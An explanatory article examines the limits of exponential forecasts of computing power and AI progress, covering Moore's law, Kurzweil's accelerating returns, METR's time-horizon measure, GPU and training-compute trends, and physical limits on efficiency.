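# Limits of exponential forecasts of computing power and technological progress

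## What do exponential forecasts of technology claim?

An exponential forecast of technology takes a quantity that has grown by a roughly constant percentage each year, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and extends the same growth into the future. Engineers have made such forecasts about computer chips since the 1960s. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil later extended them to technology as a whole, and since 2025 researchers who test AI systems have drawn similar curves for what those systems can do. If constant percentage growth lasts, it soon produces very large numbers. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. Critics doubt that such growth will last. Some expect it to flatten into an S-curve, and others argue that each further advance takes more effort than the one before.

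### Three growth curves

Growth is exponential when a quantity increases in proportion to its own size. Write x for the quantity, x₀ for its starting value and r for its growth rate. Then

dx/dt = r·x, which gives x(t) = x₀·e^(rt).

If a quantity x grows exponentially at rate r, its doubling time is about 0.69 divided by r, however large x becomes. At 7% a year, the doubling time is about ten years.

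Logistic growth adds a ceiling, K, a level that the quantity approaches and never passes:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K), which gives x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1)·e^(−rt)).

While x is tiny next to K, the bracket in the first formula is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x rises, the bracket shrinks and growth falls below exponential. Growth per unit of time peaks when x reaches half the ceiling K, the inflection point, and then declines, which gives the curve its S shape. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives one reason why knowledge might grow this way: if the number of useful facts about nature is finite, new ones get harder to find as fewer remain.

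Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth because each doubling takes less time than the last. Sandberg's overview includes a general rule, dx/dt = g·x^φ, in which the exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly past growth feeds further growth. The curve is exponential when φ equals 1 and hyperbolic when φ is above 1. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date. No real quantity does that, so something outside the model must change the growth by then.

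All three curves in the table below start at 1 and initially double about once per period. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000. The hyperbolic curve has φ = 1.1, just above the value for exponential growth.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 25.7 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 3,250 |
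| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 135,000 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 55 million |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 1.9 quadrillion |

For two periods the curves lie within about a tenth of one another, and ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. The logistic curve stays close to the exponential for longer. After four doublings it is less than 2% lower, although it will level off below 1,000 while the exponential grows without limit. The hyperbolic curve diverges earlier because every doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 14.4 periods.

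Forecasters usually plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. On that scale exponential growth is a straight line, logistic growth bends downward towards a flat top, and hyperbolic growth bends upward. Because the exponential line is straight, it has no "knee", or moment when it turns from flat to steep. The apparent knee on an ordinary scale changes position with the height of the vertical axis.

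### Moore's law

The best-known exponential forecast began as an argument about manufacturing cost. In April 1965 Gordon Moore directed research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which are chips with many electronic components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) pointed out that adding components to a simple circuit makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and package. Past a certain number, more of the finished circuits are defective, so the cost per component rises. In 1965 the cheapest design had about 50 components. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

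According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, and extended it by a decade. He checked that the components would fit on the silicon. At spacings already possible in 1965, 65,000 of them would fill about a quarter of a square inch. He called the rate over the longer term "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years.

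In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, revised the rate at an engineering conference. In the version people now call Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over ten years, that multiplies the number by about 32, compared with 1,024 for yearly doubling. The law in this form covers only transistor counts, not speed, the price of a calculation, or what software can do with the hardware.

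### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Shorter distances between components let a chip run faster, so Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated that computing power quadrupled every two years, where Moore had counted a doubling. He also plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale the points curved upward, because the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote.

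Integrated circuits are the fifth technology on this chart, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Kurzweil calls each of them a paradigm and grants that each follows an S-curve. He expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019. He argues that a new paradigm takes over whenever an old one nears its limit, so that computing power keeps growing exponentially across the whole series. His candidate for the sixth paradigm was three-dimensional circuitry. Showing that one technology has levelled off therefore does not refute his forecast. A critic has to show that at some point no new paradigm will take over, or that the series as a whole has a limit within reach.

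Why should a successor always arrive in time? Kurzweil's answer is feedback, and he puts it into a small model. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁·W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power, dW/dt = c₂·V. Substituting one into the other gives dW/dt = c₁·c₂·W, the exponential equation. He then adds spending on computation, N, which has itself grown exponentially, so that dW/dt = c₂·N·V. Now the growth rate rises exponentially too, and the result is what he calls a double exponential. (The solution he prints for this second case actually simplifies to an exponent in t², which grows more slowly than his assumptions imply. The curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

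The forecast depends on the second assumption, that a unit of computing adds as much to knowledge late in the process as it did early on. If ideas get harder to find, so that each unit adds less, growth in the first version of the model is slower than exponential, and only rising spending can make up the difference.

The fitted curve implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months in 2050. Unlike a hyperbolic curve, it stays finite at every date, so it has no singularity in the mathematical sense of a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Kurzweil, who made the word famous, uses it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) for a period in which change becomes too fast for unaided human beings to follow, and he stresses that growth rates "will still be finite". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) instead explains his "Singularity"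 in the mathematical sense, with the rate of progress rising towards infinity. One of the nine meanings on Sandberg's list, which he attributes in part to the physicist Theodore Modis, places the singularity at the inflection point of a logistic curve, where growth begins to slow.

To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In the 2001 essay, he predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049. He thought errors in this estimate mattered little. On his curve, computing power grows tenfold roughly every three years in the 2020s, so a brain estimate ten times too low would delay the first date by only about three years. Errors in the growth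 rate would matter much more because they compound.

Kurzweil's two most quoted dates, 2029 and 2045, are for advances in intelligence. *The Singularity Is Near* predicts that computers will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, which requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes the stronger claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and the forecast that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

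Kurzweil argues that the law applies to far more than computers, including DNA sequencing, communications and the shrinking size of devices. He bases this on a general claim about evolution, that each stage, biological or technical, supplies better tools for making the next. He estimates that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His total treats each decade as if all of it ran at the rate reached at its end. A smoothly rising rate gives about 15,000 years, which hardly weakens his point.

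The broadest version of the argument is a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity" in the 2005 book. It shows turning points from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, and both axes are logarithmic. The events fall close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking from two billion years after the origin of life to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

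On the chart of computing prices, only the vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means exponential growth. On this chart both axes are logarithmic, and the line runs roughly along the diagonal, which means that each gap between events is a roughly constant fraction of the time remaining until the present. Events spaced this way crowd towards a single date, as the doublings of a hyperbolic curve do. That date is "the present", from which the chart counts backwards, so part of the dramatic effect comes from the choice of axis. The pattern also depends on which events go on the list. Kurzweil answered that objection by combining fifteen lists from different sources, and credits Modis with condensing them into 28 milestones. Modis drew a very different forecast from such data.

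### METR's time horizon

Kurzweil had no direct measure of machine ability, so he used computing power instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a direct measure in March 2025. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the system itself may need only a few minutes.

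METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Staff assemble a suite of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. They pay experienced professionals to attempt the tasks and take the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length; where they lack such times they use estimates. They then give every task to the AI system six times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next step, a logistic regression predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. In symbols,

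ln(p / (1 − p)) = β·(ln h − ln t),

where p is the chance of success, t the human time and β the steepness of the decline. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The logistic curve in this step describes how success falls with task length at one moment. It has nothing to do with growth over time levelling off. Growth enters when METR plots the horizons of successive systems against their release dates.

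*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, reported that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. A follow-up, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), gave four months as the possible faster doubling time. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the doubling time as 196 days since 2019, 131 days for systems released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024 (METR 2026).

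These numbers lead to very different forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. A year of growth at the long-run pace would raise that to about 19 hours, and a year at the pace since 2024 would raise it to about 93 hours. Both forecasts are exponential and use the same organisation's data, differing only in the year the trend starts.

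The individual estimates are uncertain as well. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. For systems since 2023, the old suite had given a doubling time of 165 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human times and found that doubling times changed less than the horizons themselves. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI.

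By May 2026 the best systems were too capable for the task suite, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), calls those capabilities "harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Growth on some abilities remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but METR's staff judged that none of the new AI evaluations the systems designed were useful.

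METR fits an exponential curve to its data because it matched the record up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR left out the logistic curve because it saw no sign of slowing and because, when the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, tiny changes in them produce very different ceilings (see the table above). This is a sound reason not to publish a ceiling, but one may still exist.

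### Three claims that often travel together

Each of these forecasts begins with the claim that some measured quantity has grown exponentially. Data can settle this if everyone agrees on the quantity and the period. The second claim is that the growth will continue. Past data alone cannot establish this, because a logistic curve far below its ceiling looks nearly the same as an exponential one. The claim needs a further reason, such as a known amount of room for further improvement in silicon chips or a mechanism that supplies new paradigms. The third claim is that AI capability will follow the curve.

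Moore made the first two claims, and limited the second to about ten years. Kurzweil made all three, and recognized that the third needed its own argument. He called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level machines. He expected the software to come from scanning the brain and copying its design, with scanners that would also improve exponentially. The language models that METR tests were instead built by training on very large amounts of data. Their progress may still show that his dates were right, but it would not confirm the argument he used to reach them.

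The third claim changes form when the forecast uses the time horizon. That curve already measures what AI systems can do, so forecasters don't have to infer ability from chips. The uncertain step is from automatically scored tasks to the rest of human work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data that AI systems have far shorter horizons on real research tasks, and that these horizons grow more slowly.

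The claims can also fail separately. AI could keep advancing through better algorithms or larger budgets even if chips stopped improving, and computing could keep getting cheaper while AI systems gain little from it. The sections below cover the evidence for each claim, starting with the record of computing hardware.

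## Has computing power grown exponentially?

Computing power has grown roughly exponentially since the 1940s, but the doubling time depends on the measure. Transistors per chip have doubled about every two years for half a century. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose quickly until 2004 but has less than doubled since. Operations per second, per dollar and per joule each have a separate historical trend, so a forecaster who refers only to "computing power" can switch between measures without readers noticing.

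### Why clock speeds stalled

Until the mid-2000s most of these measures rose together. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM (1974) had worked out why in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C·V²·f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the switching frequency. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage to match. C falls to 0.7 and V² to about 0.5, while the smaller transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor therefore halves. So does its area, which means that each square millimetre of the chip gives off the same heat as before, with twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. Kurzweil's estimate that computing power quadrupled every two years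 relied on both gains, more transistors and faster ones.

The voltage could not keep falling because a transistor leaks a little current even when off, and the leak grows at least tenfold for each tenth of a volt that engineers cut from its turn-on voltage. By the mid-2000s further cuts would have wasted too much power, and supply voltages settled near one volt. With voltage fixed, the same shrink doubles the heat per square millimetre, and still raises it by about 40% if the clock speed doesn't change.

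Intel sold a Pentium 4 running at 3.8 billion cycles per second in 2004 and cancelled a faster version the same year. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 billion in short bursts. Transistor counts kept rising, from 42 million on the Pentium 4 of 2000 to 208 billion in Nvidia's B200 of 2024, which joins two pieces of silicon in one package. Designers used the extra transistors for units that work in parallel, which help only with work that can be split into parts. The matrix multiplications inside AI systems split very well, so AI has gained from these chips, while many ordinary programs have gained little.

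### Tuomi's case against Moore's law

In 2002, two years before the stall, the Finnish computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the law had never been valid. He first showed how its meaning had drifted. By 1975 Moore himself was counting components on the most complex chip instead of the chip with the lowest cost per component. During the 1980s other people began to quote a doubling time of 18 months, which Moore denied ever giving, and they later applied it to processor speed, whole computers and prices. None of these claims follows from the others, though any of them might be true.

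Moore checked his forecast loosely. He had predicted 65,000 components for 1975. As evidence, he used a new memory device that Intel dropped within months. It held 16,384 bits, though he calculated as if it had about 64,000 components. Larger chips and finer components accounted for a 640-fold increase since 1959, and Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness".

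The growth trend also depends on how chips are dated. A 16-kilobit memory chip could be dated to 1976, when it was first sold, or perhaps to 1983, based on the volume shipped. Choosing between such dates for each chip can make uneven growth look steady.

Tuomi plotted the transistor counts of all Intel's processors and found that they doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The counts then jumped, partly because Intel moved cache memory, which packs transistors densely, onto the processor chip. This change took one Celeron processor from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within months.

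He concluded that semiconductors had not followed Moore's law at all, which is more than his numbers support. They run from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, an average doubling time of 24.5 months, which is almost exactly the rate Moore gave in 1975. The 18-month version of the law does fail badly, since it predicts about 1.4 billion more transistors than the Pentium 4 had. Growth was also far from smooth, so an exponential trend describes the full thirty years well but five-year periods poorly. Extending the series to the B200 gives a doubling time of 2.0 years over 53 years, although this compares a small general-purpose processor with a very large specialised one.

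Tuomi's argument about prices contains an error. Economists adjust computer prices for quality by estimating what buyers pay for more memory, a faster processor and so on. Tuomi took one such estimate from Ernst Berndt and colleagues, in which the adjusted price of desktop computers fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, by 34% a year to 1994 and by 41% a year to 1999. He converted these rates into halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months, and so rejected the claim that the price of computing halves every 18 months. But he calculated the times as if prices were rising at those rates. A price that drops 41% a year halves in ln 2 / −ln 0.59 ≈ 1.3 years, or 16 months. The correct figures are 42, 20 and 16 months, so on this estimate prices fell more slowly than the 18-month rule until the mid-1990s and faster afterwards. The rule remains doubtful, because another estimate he cites shows prices falling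 only 17% a year between 1995 and 2000.

His account of demand has held up better. In the late 1960s chipmakers could build more complex circuits than they knew how to use, until calculators and memory chips provided a market for them. The personal computer created new demand in the 1980s, and the web did in the 1990s. Between these periods, growth could stop. The speed ratings of Intel's processors, for example, did not rise for about three and a half years after 1982. Kurzweil's model does not account for this dependence on demand, because in it better computers produce better computers whether or not anyone finds a new use for them.

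### Kurzweil's answer

Kurzweil published a reply, *Exponential Growth an Illusion?*, on his website. His arguments in his 2001 essay and *The Singularity Is Near* address Tuomi's criticism on three points, with mixed success.

Kurzweil never based his forecast on Moore's law alone, so he is right that uneven transistor counts on Intel's chips do not undermine his century-long series. The same defence does not work for prices, because he forecasts calculations per dollar.

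The charge of shifting definitions does not apply to him either. His 2005 book gives a separate doubling time for each quantity, such as 2.0 years for transistors on Intel's processors and 1.8 years for processor performance. The first number matches Tuomi's data. But the book also charts clock speed as an exponential trend and projects it into the next decade, though Intel had run into the limit on clock speed a year before the book came out.

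Another difference is that Kurzweil counts raw calculations per dollar, whereas the price indices Tuomi uses measure what a better computer is worth to its buyer. That value also depends on parts such as the screen and disk, and a processor twice as fast rarely makes the computer twice as useful. Prices can therefore fall by 41% a year on an economist's index while the price of a calculation falls by 50%, which doubles the number of calculations per dollar. Kurzweil's measure suits forecasts of how much calculation people will be able to afford, while Tuomi's is better for judging what they gain from it.

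### The record since the nineteenth century

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007) made the most careful attempt to measure raw performance over the long run. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, he put hand calculation, mechanical calculators and electronic computers on one scale of standard operations and worked out the cost of each operation. He found that performance had improved since hand calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, or 41 to 46 doublings. The factor is larger when cost is measured in hours of work than in constant dollars, because wages rose faster than prices. Nordhaus also found that performance-based prices fell considerably faster than official price statistics indicated, which supports Kurzweil on the last point.

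The growth was not steady, however. Nordhaus found that progress was modest until a sharp break around the Second World War and very fast afterward, whereas Kurzweil drew a smooth curve through much the same history.

Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Jessika Trancik and Paul Gonzales (2011) tested the shape of such curves statistically in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology*. They used six data series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which began in the nineteenth century. For all six, they rejected growth with a constant doubling time but could not reject growth with a shrinking one. They also asked whether such trends could last.

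This is good evidence that one exponential does not fit the whole period, but weaker evidence for steady acceleration, because two ordinary exponentials, a slow one before 1940 and a fast one after it, also bend upward when plotted as a single series. If the doubling time shrinks every year, it should be shorter now than in 2000, but if the acceleration was a single jump from mechanical to electronic machines, it need not happen again.

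Energy efficiency, one measure of progress in computing, has improved more slowly since about 2000. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Jonathan Koomey and colleagues, 2011) found that operations per joule had doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009. *Moore's Law Might Be Slowing Down, But Not Energy Efficiency* (Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, 2015) put the doubling time for processors at full load since 2000 at about 2.7 years. The slowdown came as Dennard scaling was ending.

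### The chips that run AI

Most AI now runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of small arithmetic units, originally designed to draw images. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the specifications of 102 such chips from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each property. For speed, they used the theoretical peak, which real programs seldom reach. The table lists how many bits a chip uses to store each number, and fewer bits make the number less precise.

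| Property of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 1.4 |
| 32-bit operations per second | 1.7 |
| 64-bit operations per second | 2.1 to 3.8, depending on the type of chip |
| Data moved to and from memory per second | 3.4 |
| 16-bit operations per second per dollar | 2.0 |
| Data moved per second per dollar | 9.2 |
| Price at launch | 5.0 |
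| Rated power use | 15 |

The same chips have improved very quickly or quite slowly, depending on the row of the table. Arithmetic has improved faster than memory, so a program that spends its time waiting for data gains much less than the top row shows. Nvidia's leading chips have become worse since 2022 at 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, because the company used the space on the chip for AI. Energy efficiency improved faster than price. For the best chip of each year, 16-bit operations per joule doubled every 1.6 years, as fast as in Koomey's long series, though 16-bit numbers are less precise than the numbers used in that series.

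To account for what customers actually buy, which list prices and specifications leave out, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, for 24 types of chip. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Twelve quarters with one such jump are weak evidence of a trend, but a longer comparison gives the same pace: Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 of 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, so performance per dollar rose 37-fold in about nine years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49% in November 2026.

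Sellers' profit margins also affect these numbers. In late 2025, Google's v6e chip delivered more than three times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB200. Much of that gap exists because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit. If Nvidia cut its prices, performance per dollar would rise without any progress in engineering.

### Coarser numbers and specialised circuits

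A large share of the recent gains came from changes that engineers can make only a few times. The simplest is to use fewer bits for each number. Halving the bits usually doubles the operations per second, since the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move. Neural networks tolerate the lower precision well, and Nvidia has gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now 4. Only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit, and Del Sozzo and colleagues call continued cuts implausible. They also criticise "Huang's law", a claim about rapid GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, because it compares older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4. By their estimate, this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

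Their own figures partly have the same problem. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for the earlier years, and the change of format counts as growth. From 2020 the 32-bit series includes a format that keeps fewer digits than ordinary 32-bit numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32 bits throughout, which is a fair comparison but misses most of what AI developers now pay for. Epoch AI multiplies operations by the number of bits, so halving a chip's bits and doubling its operations doesn't count as growth. Its figure of 49% a year is therefore not inflated by changes in the number of bits.

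Specialised circuits are the other big source of gains. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, units that only multiply and add small blocks of numbers. An ordinary core fetches and decodes an instruction for each multiplication, which can take far more energy than the multiplication itself. The first tensor cores did 64 multiplications and additions in one step, so the operations shared that overhead. Later versions handle larger blocks, but enlarging the blocks saves little once the overhead is a small part of the total energy.

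At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that the peak speed of a single Nvidia chip on AI work had risen about a thousandfold in ten years. He credited a factor of 16 to less precise numbers, 12.5 to instructions that do more work at once, 2 to skipping zeros and only 2.5 to smaller transistors. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, and smaller transistors supplied little more than one of them. Dally's figures describe peak speeds on work that suits the chip, and Nvidia has an interest in showing what its designers add. Still, the figures make it hard to see the decade's growth as a continuation of Moore's law. Further growth at that pace would need new improvements of a similar size, and nobody can predict those from the past trend.

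### How Kurzweil's hardware forecasts turned out

Kurzweil gave dates for his projections of computing power, so they can be checked. The earliest dates in this table come from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which already used his estimate that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 computer performs a trillion calculations per second | 2009 | Correct if graphics chips count: a $199 graphics card reached this speed in 2008 |
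| The fastest supercomputers match the brain estimate | 2009 | About three years late: the leader in late 2009 was some eleven times too slow |
| $1,000 buys the brain estimate | 2019, moved to about 2023 in the 2001 essay | Wrong: about 100 times too little in early 2023 |

The last row counts 16-bit operations on Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599. This is the most favourable reasonable count. With 32-bit operations, the shortfall is nearly 400-fold. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would reduce the shortfall by less than a factor of two.

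Computing power per dollar has been falling further behind Kurzweil's forecast. A hundredfold miss after more than twenty years of exponential growth doesn't by itself mean that the forecast growth rate was far off, but his curve has the doubling time shrinking to about eleven months by 2025, while the measured doubling time for AI chips per dollar is 1.7 to 2 years. On Epoch AI's figures, the average $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 9 × 10^13 16-bit operations per second, roughly 230 times less than his target. At 49% growth a year, it would reach the target around 2039. Slower growth also makes errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power matter more than Kurzweil said they would. A tenfold error now shifts the date by almost six years, compared with three on his curve.

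He did somewhat better on the technology. Transistor counts kept rising after 2019, the latest date he had allowed for the end of Moore's law. Three-dimensional circuits, his candidate for the next paradigm, are now used in memory, including the stacked chips that serve as fast memory beside a data-centre GPU. Processors are still mostly flat, and their gains have come from parallel and specialised designs. Even if those designs count as a new paradigm, they have not returned progress to his curve. AI companies passed his estimate of the brain's computing power long ago by spending more. About twenty of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that estimate, and together they cost around half a million dollars in 2025.

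## What limits computing power, and when would AI feel it?

By one careful estimate, today's kind of chip could become about 200 times more energy-efficient before reaching physical limits, which would take one or two decades at past rates. AI developers will probably meet other limits first. The computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, much faster than chips have improved, because companies have bought more chips and run them for longer. They cannot keep multiplying their chips or training time, and forecasts of a slowdown cluster between 2027 and 2029. How much AI progress would then slow depends largely on whether better algorithms can make up for the slower growth in computation.

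### How much energy a calculation needs

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k·T·ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Ordinary logic erases bits all the time. An AND gate takes in two bits and returns one, and nobody can work out both inputs from an output of 0. The lost information ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

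Real chips use far more energy than this. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the energy needed to switch one logic gate at between 10^-16 and 10^-13 joules, or roughly 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's bound. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors.) Part of the gap is unavoidable, because heat would keep flipping a bit held in place by only the minimum energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that even an ideal transistor of the present kind would need about 10 to 350 times the bound per switch.

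One arithmetic operation also requires many transistors to switch. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs at least about 300 transistors, of which about a tenth switch at any one time. Each operation therefore takes at least about 30 switches, and the circuits that control the calculation could raise that number to 3,000.

The wires between transistors probably use more energy than the transistors themselves. Charging a wire takes energy in proportion to its length, its capacitance per centimetre and the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but the capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed since 2007, and leakage stops engineers from lowering the voltage very far. Fetching one bit from a separate memory chip, which requires long wires, takes about 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit calculation.

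Ho and colleagues gave each of these quantities a range of plausible best values and drew from the ranges at random many times. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. After adjusting for the number of bits, that is about 207 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

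The estimate covers only digital chips that lose the energy of each switch as heat and keep memory separate from logic. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation without erasing information, and so avoid Landauer's minimum energy loss. Engineers have built circuits on this principle that waste less energy, but a full processor would need a very different design. Kurzweil's defenders can therefore hope for a new paradigm, though they can't use the record of CMOS to predict when it will arrive.

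### Turning a ceiling into a date

If a quantity grows exponentially towards a known ceiling, the time left is

years left = log₂(limit / present level) × doubling time.

A 207-fold improvement in energy efficiency takes 7.7 doublings (log₂ 207). Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years, which puts the ceiling 21 years away, around 2044. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a doubling time of 1.6 years for the best Nvidia chips, which puts it 12 years away, around 2035. A fivefold error in the ceiling would shift the 2044 date by about six years. Using the 1.6-year doubling time instead shifts it by more than eight, even though both doubling times come from measurements of recent chips.

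The formula also assumes growth continues at its full rate until it reaches the ceiling. On a logistic curve, the yearly percentage gain has halved by the time the quantity reaches half its ceiling, so engineers would notice the slowdown years before the calculated date.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer that turned all its mass into energy for computing could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. An H100 performs about 10^15. Closing that gap would take 119 doublings, or nearly 240 years at one doubling every two years, so Lloyd's limit is compatible with almost any forecast for this century. He notes that such a machine, using its full memory, would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. He also calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and ingenuity could run out long before computers approach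 the physical limit.

Even the nearer limit on efficiency would affect AI companies' costs only gradually. An H100 cost about $30,000 in August 2023, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000 at American industrial prices. Chips would have to become ten times cheaper, with no gain in efficiency, before the electricity to run them cost as much as they did. Getting enough electricity to one place is a harder problem than paying for it.

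### Why training compute has grown fivefold a year

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The total increase over that period is roughly 10,000-fold. Epoch AI has also worked out the sources of growth for a slightly slower trend, 4.2-fold a year since 2018.

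| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each training run | 1.69 | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 27% |

(The three factors multiply to 3.6 rather than 4.2 because some models are missing data.) Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth. Even if chips kept improving at the same rate for decades, growth in training compute would slow sharply once companies stopped adding chips and lengthening runs.

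The length of a run will probably stop growing first. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. An earlier start allows a longer run but commits the developer to older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate r, the value of a run of length L is proportional to

L·e^(−rL),

which is greatest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year per dollar and algorithms threefold. Then r = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 1.4, and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Leading runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, so they would reach this limit around May 2027, though the 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold.

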